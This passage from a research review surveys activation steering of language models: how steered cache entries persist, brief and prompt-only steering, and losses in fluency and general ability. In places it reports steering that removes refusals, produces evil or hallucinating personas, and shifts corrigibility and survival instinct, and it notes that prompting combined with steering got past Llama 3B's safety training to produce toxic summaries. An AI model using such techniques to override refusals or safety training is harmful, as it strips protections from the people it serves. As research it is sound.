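Steering changed the probability by a median factor of 793 at tokens right after a steered break, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. At all other tokens, the median ratio between the two runs was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of the 1.9 million ratios were above 10. A reset after each break would therefore have changed very little. The vector mostly acts by changing the first word of a paragraph, and the model then continues from that word.

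The test compares only the probability of the word that appeared, so it could miss changes among the alternatives. Many words in a worked solution are also nearly certain, and a probability of 0.99 can hardly rise. The result also does not mean that occasional steering is always safe. At twice the full strength, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters ran to its token limit in 39 per cent of answers, and Vitenko did not test how much the cache contributed.

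### A case where the cache matters a great deal

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe an edit that later tokens clearly read from the cache. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle in which moves change a state and the model writes down the state after each move. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves.

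They then changed the hidden state of one written token to represent the opposite bit, without changing the token in the text. The model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in another. Equally complex edits in random directions had the same effect about 2 per cent of the time. In the first version, blocking one attention link from the edited token at layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the effect.

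The effect lasted when the model wrote the states itself. In the second version of the puzzle, the model followed the edited path in about 86 per cent of cases at each of the next three states. Here the change probably passes from the cache to the text. A reset before the model writes the next state would restore the correct bit, because the text still shows it, but once the model has written a wrong state, the text contains the error.

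The contrast with VERS suggests that altering a cache entry matters when later tokens depend on the information in it. Solving the puzzle requires looking up the last state, but a worked solution may rarely depend on what is stored at a paragraph break.

### Adding a vector and taking it away again

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the effect of steering soon stops depending on the vector. They used vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into Spanish, built from the average outputs of a few attention heads on correctly worked examples. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping everything the layers in between had computed. If those layers had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived.

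In all 14 cases, across two models and four kinds of word task, subtraction at an early layer removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B or layers 18 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B.

This tests persistence across layers and gives little direct evidence about persistence across tokens. It does suggest that the effect still depends on the added vector through most of the layers, so a later token would have to be influenced through the steered keys and values or through the words. The vectors were also unusually large, and smaller ones might behave differently. In the two settings that the researchers examined most closely, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between hidden states for prompts with correct and shuffled examples.

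### Steering only the first few tokens

If much of steering's effect persists through the sampled words, steering briefly at the start may be enough. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this with Prefix Steering, which applies an ordinary steering vector only to the last token of the prompt and sometimes the next few tokens. They used four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and writing the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or as plain text.

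Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and harmed accuracy less on unrelated or underlying tasks. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made OLMo 3 7B begin its answer with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering. Steering throughout was sometimes more effective.

The refusal could easily come from the word "Sorry" alone. The formatting tasks are more surprising, because the model reasons through the problem before it reaches the answer the steering was meant to change. Either the altered cache entries still affect the output at that point, or the early steering changed the reasoning in a way that leads to the chosen format. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments which explanation is right. Resetting the cache after the steered tokens and letting the model continue would distinguish between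 them.

They also worked out how much stronger a single steered token must be to replace many. Suppose that steering adds λr to the hidden states of a set of tokens S, and that a later token gives each token i an attention weight w_i. If the weights stay the same, steering only token j has the same effect on that head's output when its strength is

β = λ · (sum of w_i over S) / w_j

For example, if 128 tokens steered at a strength of 0.1 all receive equal attention, steering just one of them needs a strength of 12.8 to have about the same effect. A token that receives half of the set's attention needs only 0.2. The match is approximate because steering also changes the attention weights, and the error bound is larger when the vector changes the attention scores more. On 100 safety prompts, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths tested.

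Matching one head's output does not guarantee the same behaviour. The right β changes as later tokens distribute their attention differently, and a perfect match might copy the harms of full steering as well as its benefits. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength by testing, and greater strength only partly made up for a shorter duration.

Their theory also links brief steering to prompting. For a given query, changing one existing token's hidden state can give an attention head exactly the output it would have if the prompt contained one more token. This requires a direction that changes how that query scores the token's key without changing the token's value. The same change also works for queries that differ from the given one only in ways irrelevant to the keys involved. For other queries, the error grows at most linearly with distance from those queries. A steered token in the cache can therefore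 act somewhat like an extra word in the prompt. The proof covers one head with everything else held fixed. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match generally got worse as the number of prompt or steered tokens grew.

### Steering only the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors specifically for use on the prompt. They wanted a model to mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still following the user's instructions. They got the best results by adding the vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and not to the answer, so the vector affected the answer mainly through the cache.

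They compared these with vectors trained for the whole sequence, both prompt and answer. AxBench, the main test, combines scores for how well the answer expresses the concept, how well it follows the instructions and how fluent it is. The mathematics results come from a small version of GSM8K, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

| Measure | Steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
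| AxBench score, 0 to 2 | Whole sequence | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Mathematics problems correct, % | None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| | Whole sequence | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Steering score on the mathematics prompts, 0 to 2 | Whole sequence | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Steering four tokens gave slightly better answers on the main test and preserved far more mathematical ability. Mathematics scores still fell by 19 to 29 percentage points, so steering can do harm even when it isn't applied to the answer. The long mathematics prompts also weakened the effect of steering on the two smaller models, where attention was divided between the four steered tokens and about a thousand others.

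Steering more of the prompt did not improve the overall score. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-32B, steering every prompt token gave the highest score for expressing the concept, 1.58, but an overall score of 0.88. Steering four tokens gave 1.33 for the concept and 1.16 overall. The number of altered cache entries therefore matters even when the operator is applied only to the prompt.

Prompt-only steering also needs 37 times less computation for the steering itself, though that was already a small quantity.

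Bao's team report that ordinary whole-sequence vectors can't just be applied to a few prompt tokens instead, because the best directions differ and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu successfully reused ordinary mean-difference vectors, but chose a new strength for each steering duration. The two teams also had different aims, and a refusal can follow from its first word, while working an unrelated concept into an answer may require steering for longer.

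### Does the change accumulate?

Researchers disagree about how much damage builds up through the cache. Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Belitsky's team, who edit the cache once before generation, also argue that repeated additions compound. But in VERS, the altered cache entries barely affected later tokens.

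The frequency of steering could explain much of this. Paragrach breaks were about 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens in Vitenko's first test. If attention were spread evenly and steering added δ to the values of 3 per cent of the tokens, the shift in a head's output would stay near 0.03δ however long the answer became. If steering instead changed every token after a 100-token prompt, the shift would be 0.5δ after 100 tokens and 0.9δ after 900. The cache would also have shifted each new token's state before the vector was added again. With VERS, dozens of unsteered tokens usually separate one addition from the next.

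Steering strength is a less likely explanation, because VERS adds a vector with the same norm as the hidden state. Text length alone is also an unlikely explanation, since answers in the VERS cache test averaged about 2,400 tokens. But length would matter more if every token were steered, because the steered share of the context would keep growing. The cache test also covers only mathematical reasoning in one small model.

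The measurements also differ. Vitenko held the words fixed, which isolates the cache's effect but excludes any damage that builds up through the text. Both effects are present when a conversation becomes incoherent. Once a steered model has written a few confused sentences, the original model would also continue them badly, so no reset would help.

The better results from brief and prompt-only steering are consistent with accumulation but don't establish it. Steering fewer tokens also means fewer direct disturbances, which would preserve more ability even if nothing accumulated in the cache. A direct test would let a model write freely with and without resets, add the same vector at every token, and compare quality as the text grows longer. None of these studies ran that test, though VERS comes closest with its paired runs over fixed text. If quality fell only when the model kept its altered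 cache, resets would be worth doing. If it fell equally in both versions, the damage would have to come from the repeated additions or from the words already generated.

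## What does steering cost in fluency, and do prompting and fine-tuning cost less?

Strong steering with an ordinary mean-difference vector makes text repetitive and eventually meaningless, and the damage often begins at about the strength where the effect becomes obvious. Prompting for the same effect and light fine-tuning usually harm the text less, but both were less effective than steering at making a model less toxic. Two methods from 2026 score higher than prompting on the main benchmark because they produce a stronger effect, but their text is no more fluent.

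### How the text breaks down

The most common failure is repetition. When Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues steered SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, towards the concept "carrot", it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over (*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, 2026).

Steering can also make a model's output ungrammatical. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model away from toxic language while it summarised an article on household energy bills. The summary included the words "the positive and the and the supportive and the generous expressions".

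A steered model may also stop doing what the user asked. In Macocco's experiments, the models that repeated the target concept also ignored instructions such as "Tell a story".

### What the measures miss

Perplexity is the usual check on fluency in steering research, and it handles repetition badly. Macocco and colleagues used a separate 13-billion-parameter model to score several short texts:

| Text | Perplexity |
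|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.3 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 |
| The opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

The meaningless text gets the best score. The last text is a correct sentence, but a single unexpected word counts for a lot when there are only seven. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average judged fluency was zero. (In the PPLM sentiment test, too, human fluency ratings fell sharply while perplexity hardly moved.)

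A simpler measure, the type-token ratio, correlated much better with judged fluency, at 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Writing the sentence twice halves the ratio to 0.3.

The ratio is also flawed, because shuffling the words of a text doesn't change it and it tends to fall as a text gets longer. Simple writing can also score worse on such measures. When Braun and colleagues made summaries easier to read, the share of distinct word pairs fell, partly because simple language uses a smaller vocabulary. The ratio worked well for Macocco's team because the steered models mostly failed by repeating themselves, but the team doubts that it would detect subtler damage.

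Human ratings are the natural standard, but they take time and raters don't always agree. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, and compared their scores with those of a 32-billion-parameter judge model. Both used a scale of 0, 1 or 2. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

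| Question | Kappa, judge and humans | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | 0.78 | 84% |
| Is the text fluent? | 0.62 | 85% |
| Does it follow the instruction? | 0.46 | 69% |
| Is it free of toxicity? (200 texts) | 0.86 | 86% |

The human raters' average kappa with one another was 0.82 on the 30 texts they all scored. The judge's kappa is lower for fluency than for concepts, even though the share of identical scores is about the same. The fluency scores must have clustered more around one value, which makes chance agreement more likely. A judge with a kappa of 0.62 is reliable enough to detect a collapse into repetition, but small differences in its fluency scores deserve little weight.

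The judge's scores were most generous for instruction following. In 176 cases, it gave a text full marks when a person gave it only 1. Most of these texts explained the instruction instead of carrying it out, for example by defining the word "belief" in response to "Explain a belief".

Broken text can score higher than sensible text on a measure of steering success. Macocco's team also compared numerical representations of each text and the target concept to measure how close they were in meaning. The repeated "Carrots are carrot" scored 0.60, while the two sensible sentences about carrots scored 0.54.

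### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues compared the three approaches on SmolLM3 and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used both the base version of each model, which has learned only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer requests, as chatbots do.

The task was to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or engineers, into replies to general prompts such as "Describe a place". For every combination of concept, method and model, the team generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. They tested five methods:

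- Inference-Time Intervention and Contrastive Activation Addition, which both add fixed vectors
- Linear AcT, which rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state so that its usual range of values matches the range for text about the concept
- a line in the prompt that tells the model it specialises in the concept
- fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, here for 30 steps on 400 sentences about the concept

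Steering could introduce the concept in base models, but doing so considerably reduced both fluency and adherence to the prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and fine-tuning beat all three on both concept and fluency, though the fine-tuned models picked up the ornate style of their training sentences. When asked to describe a sound, a model fine-tuned on sentences about socks wrote of something "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

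Steering had little effect on instruction-tuned models. Concept scores were barely above those of the unsteered models, and most texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but only because steering had changed the texts so little.

Not all instruction-tuned models show this resistance. Panickssery's team, for example, used steering to change the behaviour of Llama 2 Chat. Macocco's task may be harder, since the vector has to make the model mention carrots in an answer about something else. The steering may also have been too weak for the models in that study. Macocco and colleagues recommend trying a range of settings for each model and goal.

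The ranking reversed when the aim was to remove toxicity. Given prompts designed to provoke toxic text, models produced less of it under all three steering methods than under prompting or fine-tuning. Steering also reduced toxicity at least mildly in most instruction-tuned models. It may have worked better than prompting because the provocation can weaken an earlier instruction to be polite, while a steering vector is applied whatever the prompt contains.

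This result covers only toxicity and fairly simple prompts. The fluency scores come from the experiments on adding concepts, so they don't show how much fluency the models lost when steering made them less toxic.

### What happens to summaries as strength rises

Braun and colleagues tested steering on a more practical task. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Mean-difference vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty.

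To check their automatic measures, they asked GPT-5 mini to score 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. These are the results for a vector that makes the language simpler:

| Steering strength | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
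| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Text quality holds up to a steering strength of about 1 and then drops quickly, though the limit varied somewhat between vectors. Sentiment steering did little harm up to about 1.5. Toxicity steering had almost no effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until the strength reached 2, probably because of the model's safety training. By then the text was breaking down into repeated toxic words.

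Before the repetition came invented facts. Braun's team checked 25 news summaries for each setting by hand and counted statements that contradicted the article:

| Model | Vector | Strength −1.5 | Strength 0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B | Reading difficulty | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B | Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The samples are small, but steering raised the count in all three cases. On Llama 8B, the vector for reading difficulty also raised it from 1 to 2 at a strength of −1.5. Sentiment steering did more harm than steering for reading difficulty, which makes sense because a cheerful summary of bad news needs good news that the source may not contain. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering, it wrote that the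 airline had won praise for reassuring passengers. The second version is readable, so a fluency score wouldn't detect the problem.

Prompting barely affected quality. Braun's team conclude that it gives weaker control than steering on small models and about equal control on large ones. In their results for Llama 1B, much of steering's advantage seems to depend on high strength. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, a neutral prompt gave −0.08 and a prompt for positive summaries gave 0.27. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. A strength of 2 is above the range where sentiment steering did little harm.

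Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance between effect and text quality. On Gemma 12B, a suitable prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination helps because it allows weaker steering. At the same strength, it can harm quality more than steering alone, as it did for topic steering on one Qwen model.

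The combination also got past safety training. It made Llama 3B write toxic summaries at moderate strengths, without the breakdown that steering alone caused.

Braun's team also tried leaving tokens unsteered when their hidden states already lay beyond the average positive example. This reduced the harm but weakened the steering effect, much like other teams' fluency guards.

Macocco's team found that steering became less effective as models grew, while Braun's team found that larger models responded more strongly and lost less quality. Their different tasks could explain the disagreement. Every summary has some tone and level of difficulty, so Braun's team only had to shift an existing property, whereas Macocco's team had to introduce an unrelated subject.

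### AxBench and its combined score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built the benchmark that most newer methods use for comparison with prompting. It takes hundreds of concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and asks a model to work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

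score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, even for a fluent answer that leaves out the concept. For each concept, the steering strength is chosen on five instructions and tested on five others. GPT-4o mini writes one prompt per concept for comparison with steering.

In the original comparison, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. These are scores on concepts seen in training, with the two newer steering methods added at the bottom:

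| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS (2026) | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The FLAS scores come from a different sample of concepts and a single steering strength, so small differences between FLAS and the other methods mean little.

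Some of the low scores may underrate sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA when labelled examples were used to choose and name the features. That still leaves them behind prompting.

AxBench is better at detecting a missing concept than a loss of fluency. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) breaks down the scores of prompting and eight steering variants on the two models. Average concept scores ranged from 0.35 to 1.26, but average fluency scores only from 0.94 to 1.13. The judge seldom gives full marks for fluency, even to readable answers from an unsteered model. A method can therefore raise its overall score a lot by including the concept more often, while modest changes in fluency barely affect it.

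### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte first measured how a steering prompt changes a model's hidden states. They ran the same response through the model with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The differences were large at some tokens and very small at others. With a prompt for sycophancy, they were largest at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could have become either flattering or neutral.

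An ordinary steering vector, which changes every token equally, left the hidden states in the layer where it was added further from those produced by prompting than no steering did. Later layers partly corrected this.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, lets the strength depend on the hidden state:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b set how much of it each token receives. In the version that did best on AxBench, training adjusts all three at every layer so that the steered hidden states match those produced by prompting.

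The AxBench breakdown shows where the gain comes from:

| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.72 | 1.76 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt Steering Replacement | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.06 | 1.86 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt Steering Replacement | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

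The combined score is an average over individual answers, so it can't be calculated from the other three columns. The concept score rises, but fluency falls slightly and the answers follow the instructions less well. Heyman and Vandeputte also attribute the improvement to stronger concepts.

A second test puts the cost of steering more directly. They steered models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and adjusted the strength until the text was as coherent as it was under a prompt for the same trait. They then compared how strongly the trait showed, on a scale from 0 to 100:

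| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitates a prompt, same strength at every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, the mean-difference vector produced less than half as much of the trait as prompting did. Vectors trained to imitate a prompt and applied at every layer matched prompting. Varying the steering strength from token to token added little here, though on AxBench it raised the combined score by 0.09 on the smaller model and 0.07 on the larger.

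Adding an instruction to the prompt can also lower coherence. In a test of formatting instructions, such as writing without commas, it did so by 2 to 9 points out of 100 on four models. Some of this drop may come from the formats themselves, since a judge could find text without commas harder to read. The best version of Prompt Steering Replacement came within four points of prompting's success rate on three of the models but was 14 points behind on Gemma-2-9B.

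Combining steering with the prompt worked better than either alone, as Braun's team also found. On Mistral 7B, a single-layer version raised the success rate from 62 to 86 per cent but lowered coherence from 82 to 76. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate rose from 86 to 93 per cent with almost no loss of coherence.

The method in *Steer Like the LLM*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is designed for single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt, according to the paper's conference page.

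### Steering in several small steps

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the vector with a small trained network. Their method, Flow-based Activation Steering or FLAS, takes a description of the concept in ordinary words and moves the hidden state in several steps:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c)

The network v computes a new direction at every step from the current hidden state h_k, the time t_k and the concept description c. N is the number of steps, normally three, and T sets the steering strength. If v always gave the same direction, the method would reduce to adding an ordinary steering vector.

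On Gemma-2-2B, taking more steps raised the combined score from 0.837 with one step to 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, but going to ten added almost nothing. The early steps move in a direction that many concepts share, and the later ones turn towards the particular concept. The changes also differ considerably from token to token, as they did in Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements of prompts.

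After training on about 16,000 concepts, FLAS can steer towards new ones without further training. On unseen concepts, it scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.762, and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.091. FLAS is clearly ahead on the smaller model, but its lead of 0.022 on the larger one may not be real, because the sampling error on the smaller model was about ±0.05 and the prompting scores come from earlier work with a different selection of concepts.

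Prompting scores much higher on AxBench with larger models, and neither team used AxBench to test a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't show whether steering would still beat prompting on the much larger models in use today.

FLAS's gain also comes mainly from a stronger effect. Training on more concepts raised the concept score and left fluency and instruction-following roughly unchanged. Its fluency holds up unusually well at high strength. At T = 4, twice the highest value used in training, Gemma-2-2B still scored about 0.85 for fluency, while a version trained without a penalty for moving different concepts in the same direction fell to about 0.2. However, FLAS slows generation, which takes about 1.5 times as long on the smaller model and 1.4 times as long on the larger.

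AxBench's combined score can reward an answer whether or not it is true. In one published example, the concept was "numerical references or identifiers", and the user asked why stars are hard to see from a city. The unsteered model explained light pollution clearly but scored zero because its answer contained no numbers. The prompted answer also scored zero. The FLAS answer included 181,000 artificial lights, $1,200 in environmental damage and 75 stars visible in the countryside. It scored 1.2, with the same fluency rating as the other two.

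## How much general ability is lost?

A steered model can lose knowledge or reasoning ability and still write fluently, so researchers also give it standard tests. The apparent loss depends heavily on the test. In the most detailed study of this question, settings chosen to reduce scores by no more than 3 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 10 points on average.

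### Setting a loss budget

Raj ran that study on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It used Contrastive Activation Addition on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (preferring to keep running), a preference for immediate rewards, and cooperation with other AI systems. Steering can increase or reduce each behaviour, which gives 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases. Each case went through four steps:

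1. Raj built the vector from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer where it changed the behaviour most.
2. At that layer, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Each strength also faced about 1,500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
3. Among the strengths that stayed within a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on every benchmark, Raj kept the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. If none qualified, the choice was zero.
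4. Raj then froze the layer and strength and tested them on new questions.

A setting survived if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and stayed within the same budget on all three benchmarks.

| Loss budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Survived retesting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

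Steering had almost the same effect on behaviour on the new questions, where it moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, as on the questions used for choosing, where the average was 0.125. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Four of Mistral's five nonzero settings held up at 1 point, compared with none of Llama 2's three. At 3 points, the number that held up ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5.

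### Why so few settings pass at one point

Raj required both the measured loss and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in score to stay within the budget. Suppose that steering turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right on a 1,500-question test. The measured change is zero, but the interval runs from about −1.01 to +1.01 points, so the setting narrowly fails a 1-point budget. Under a 3-point budget, a setting with the same uncertainty could show a loss of almost 2 points and still pass.

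A harmless setting is less likely to pass three benchmarks than one. If it had an even chance of passing each, and the results were independent, it would pass all three only one time in eight. Some settings pass the first round by luck and then fail a retest on new questions.

Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at one point may partly reflect these cautious intervals. The other 15 settings weren't shown to lose less than one point, but this doesn't mean they lost more than that.

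### What the three benchmarks missed

Raj evaluated the settings from the 3-point budget on two further tests that had not been used to choose them. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.6 per cent on average, or about 0.06 nats per token. It tended to rise more when the added vector was longer relative to the hidden state (rank correlation 0.82). On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average.

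Only 14 of the 56 settings had a GSM8K loss that was clearly more than chance. The other 42 may also have reduced accuracy, because a test of just 64 questions can miss a real loss. For example, a model that loses ten correct answers and gains four has a measured loss of 9.4 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 2. The average over all settings is more reliable than any single result, but less reliable than an average of 56 independent tests, because every setting was tested on the same 64 questions.

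Multiple-choice exams can miss this kind of damage because the model hardly writes anything. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered only the last token position, which during generation means every new token in turn. An MMLU question takes a single pass, so steering was applied only once, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered all positions, including the question itself, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent.

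Raj's steering also begins where the answer begins, so choosing a letter on MMLU probably depends on very few steered positions, while a written solution to a mathematics problem has hundreds. HellaSwag falls in between because the model has to score whole continuations, which may be why it was often the benchmark closest to the limit on three of the four models. In a written solution, one wrong step can also make all the later ones wrong, and steering can make the model attend less to the numbers it needs.

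Bhandari and Wade mainly studied whether steering reduces general ability more in a model whose weights have been compressed to save memory. When steering changed sentiment by the same amount, the loss on GSM8K differed by only about one point between 8-bit and uncompressed models, and the results for 4-bit models were inconclusive. Compression alone sometimes did far more harm, as when storing Mistral 7B's weights in 4 bits cut its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent without steering.

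A steered model may fail to finish its answer, which a multiple-choice test can't show. Raj had four models write freely on 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 when steered towards hallucination. The other three models always finished.

### Stronger effects and larger losses

Mean-difference vectors are an old method, and newer methods might lose less general ability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measured how well each method introduced a concept, and averaged eleven side effects on language quality, safety and ability. The ability tests included MMLU and competition mathematics.

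Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No steering method, on either model, introduced the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. This was true even of Prompt Steering Replacement, which beats prompting on AxBench. This comparison uses an average that weights all eleven side effects equally, so it is a poor guide for someone who cares about only one of them. Some methods did beat prompting on particular abilities.

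Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they depended on what the vector represented and didn't come from small disturbances in general.

The losses also depended on the language of the prompt. With a mean-difference vector on the smaller model, instruction-following scores fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2 for English prompts, and by 0.61 for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The concept score rose by 0.31 in both cases. Someone checking a loss limit only in English would have underestimated the loss in the other languages by more than half.

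### Random directions with the same KL divergence

A large enough disturbance of any kind might change a model's answers about sycophancy or survival. To rule this out, researchers often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, but vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Raj therefore also matched the vectors by KL divergence, following a method from Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026).

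For each of the 109 distinct nonzero settings, Raj measured the average KL(original‖steered) on 48 prompts about the six *other* behaviours. He then drew 20 random directions and adjusted the strength of each to cause the same divergence on those prompts, to within 10 per cent, which worked for 94.7 per cent of them. He compared the setting's effect on the target behaviour with the effects of the matched random directions.

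The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones moved it by 0.000 to 0.014, depending on the model. In 80 to 91 per cent of settings, depending on the model, the real vector did better than all or nearly all of the 20 random vectors it was compared with. The effect on behaviour therefore comes from the vector's direction, not just from how much it disturbs the output. The comparison measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the real vectors reduce general ability more or less than random ones.

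Nor does it show that the vector is the only direction that works. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost exactly at right angles to the vector, so beating it is a fairly low bar. Luo and colleagues looked at directions in between, using a vector against sycophancy on Qwen3-14B and the same KL divergence for all of them:

| Cosine with the steering vector | Share of the vector's effect |
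|---|---|
| about 0.3 | 73% |
| about 0.5 | 85% |
| about 0.7 | 91% |
| 1 (the vector itself) | 100% |

None of the 320 purely random directions in *SteerCheck* matched the vector's effect, but on average they produced 26.5 per cent of it, far more than in Raj's study. The two studies used different models and scores. Raj also averaged over settings that increase a behaviour and settings that reduce it, so a general push one way would largely cancel out, while *SteerCheck* measured one behaviour in one direction.

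### How far the benefit carries over

Steering can also work less well on questions other than those used to choose it. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on questions about politics, and the other way round. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but it was clearly more than chance in only nine. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically had a little under half as much effect on the other. Hallucination vectors carried over better. In seven of eight cases they moved answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in the intended direction.

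Free writing was the harder test. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without knowing how the answer had been steered:

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Original | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
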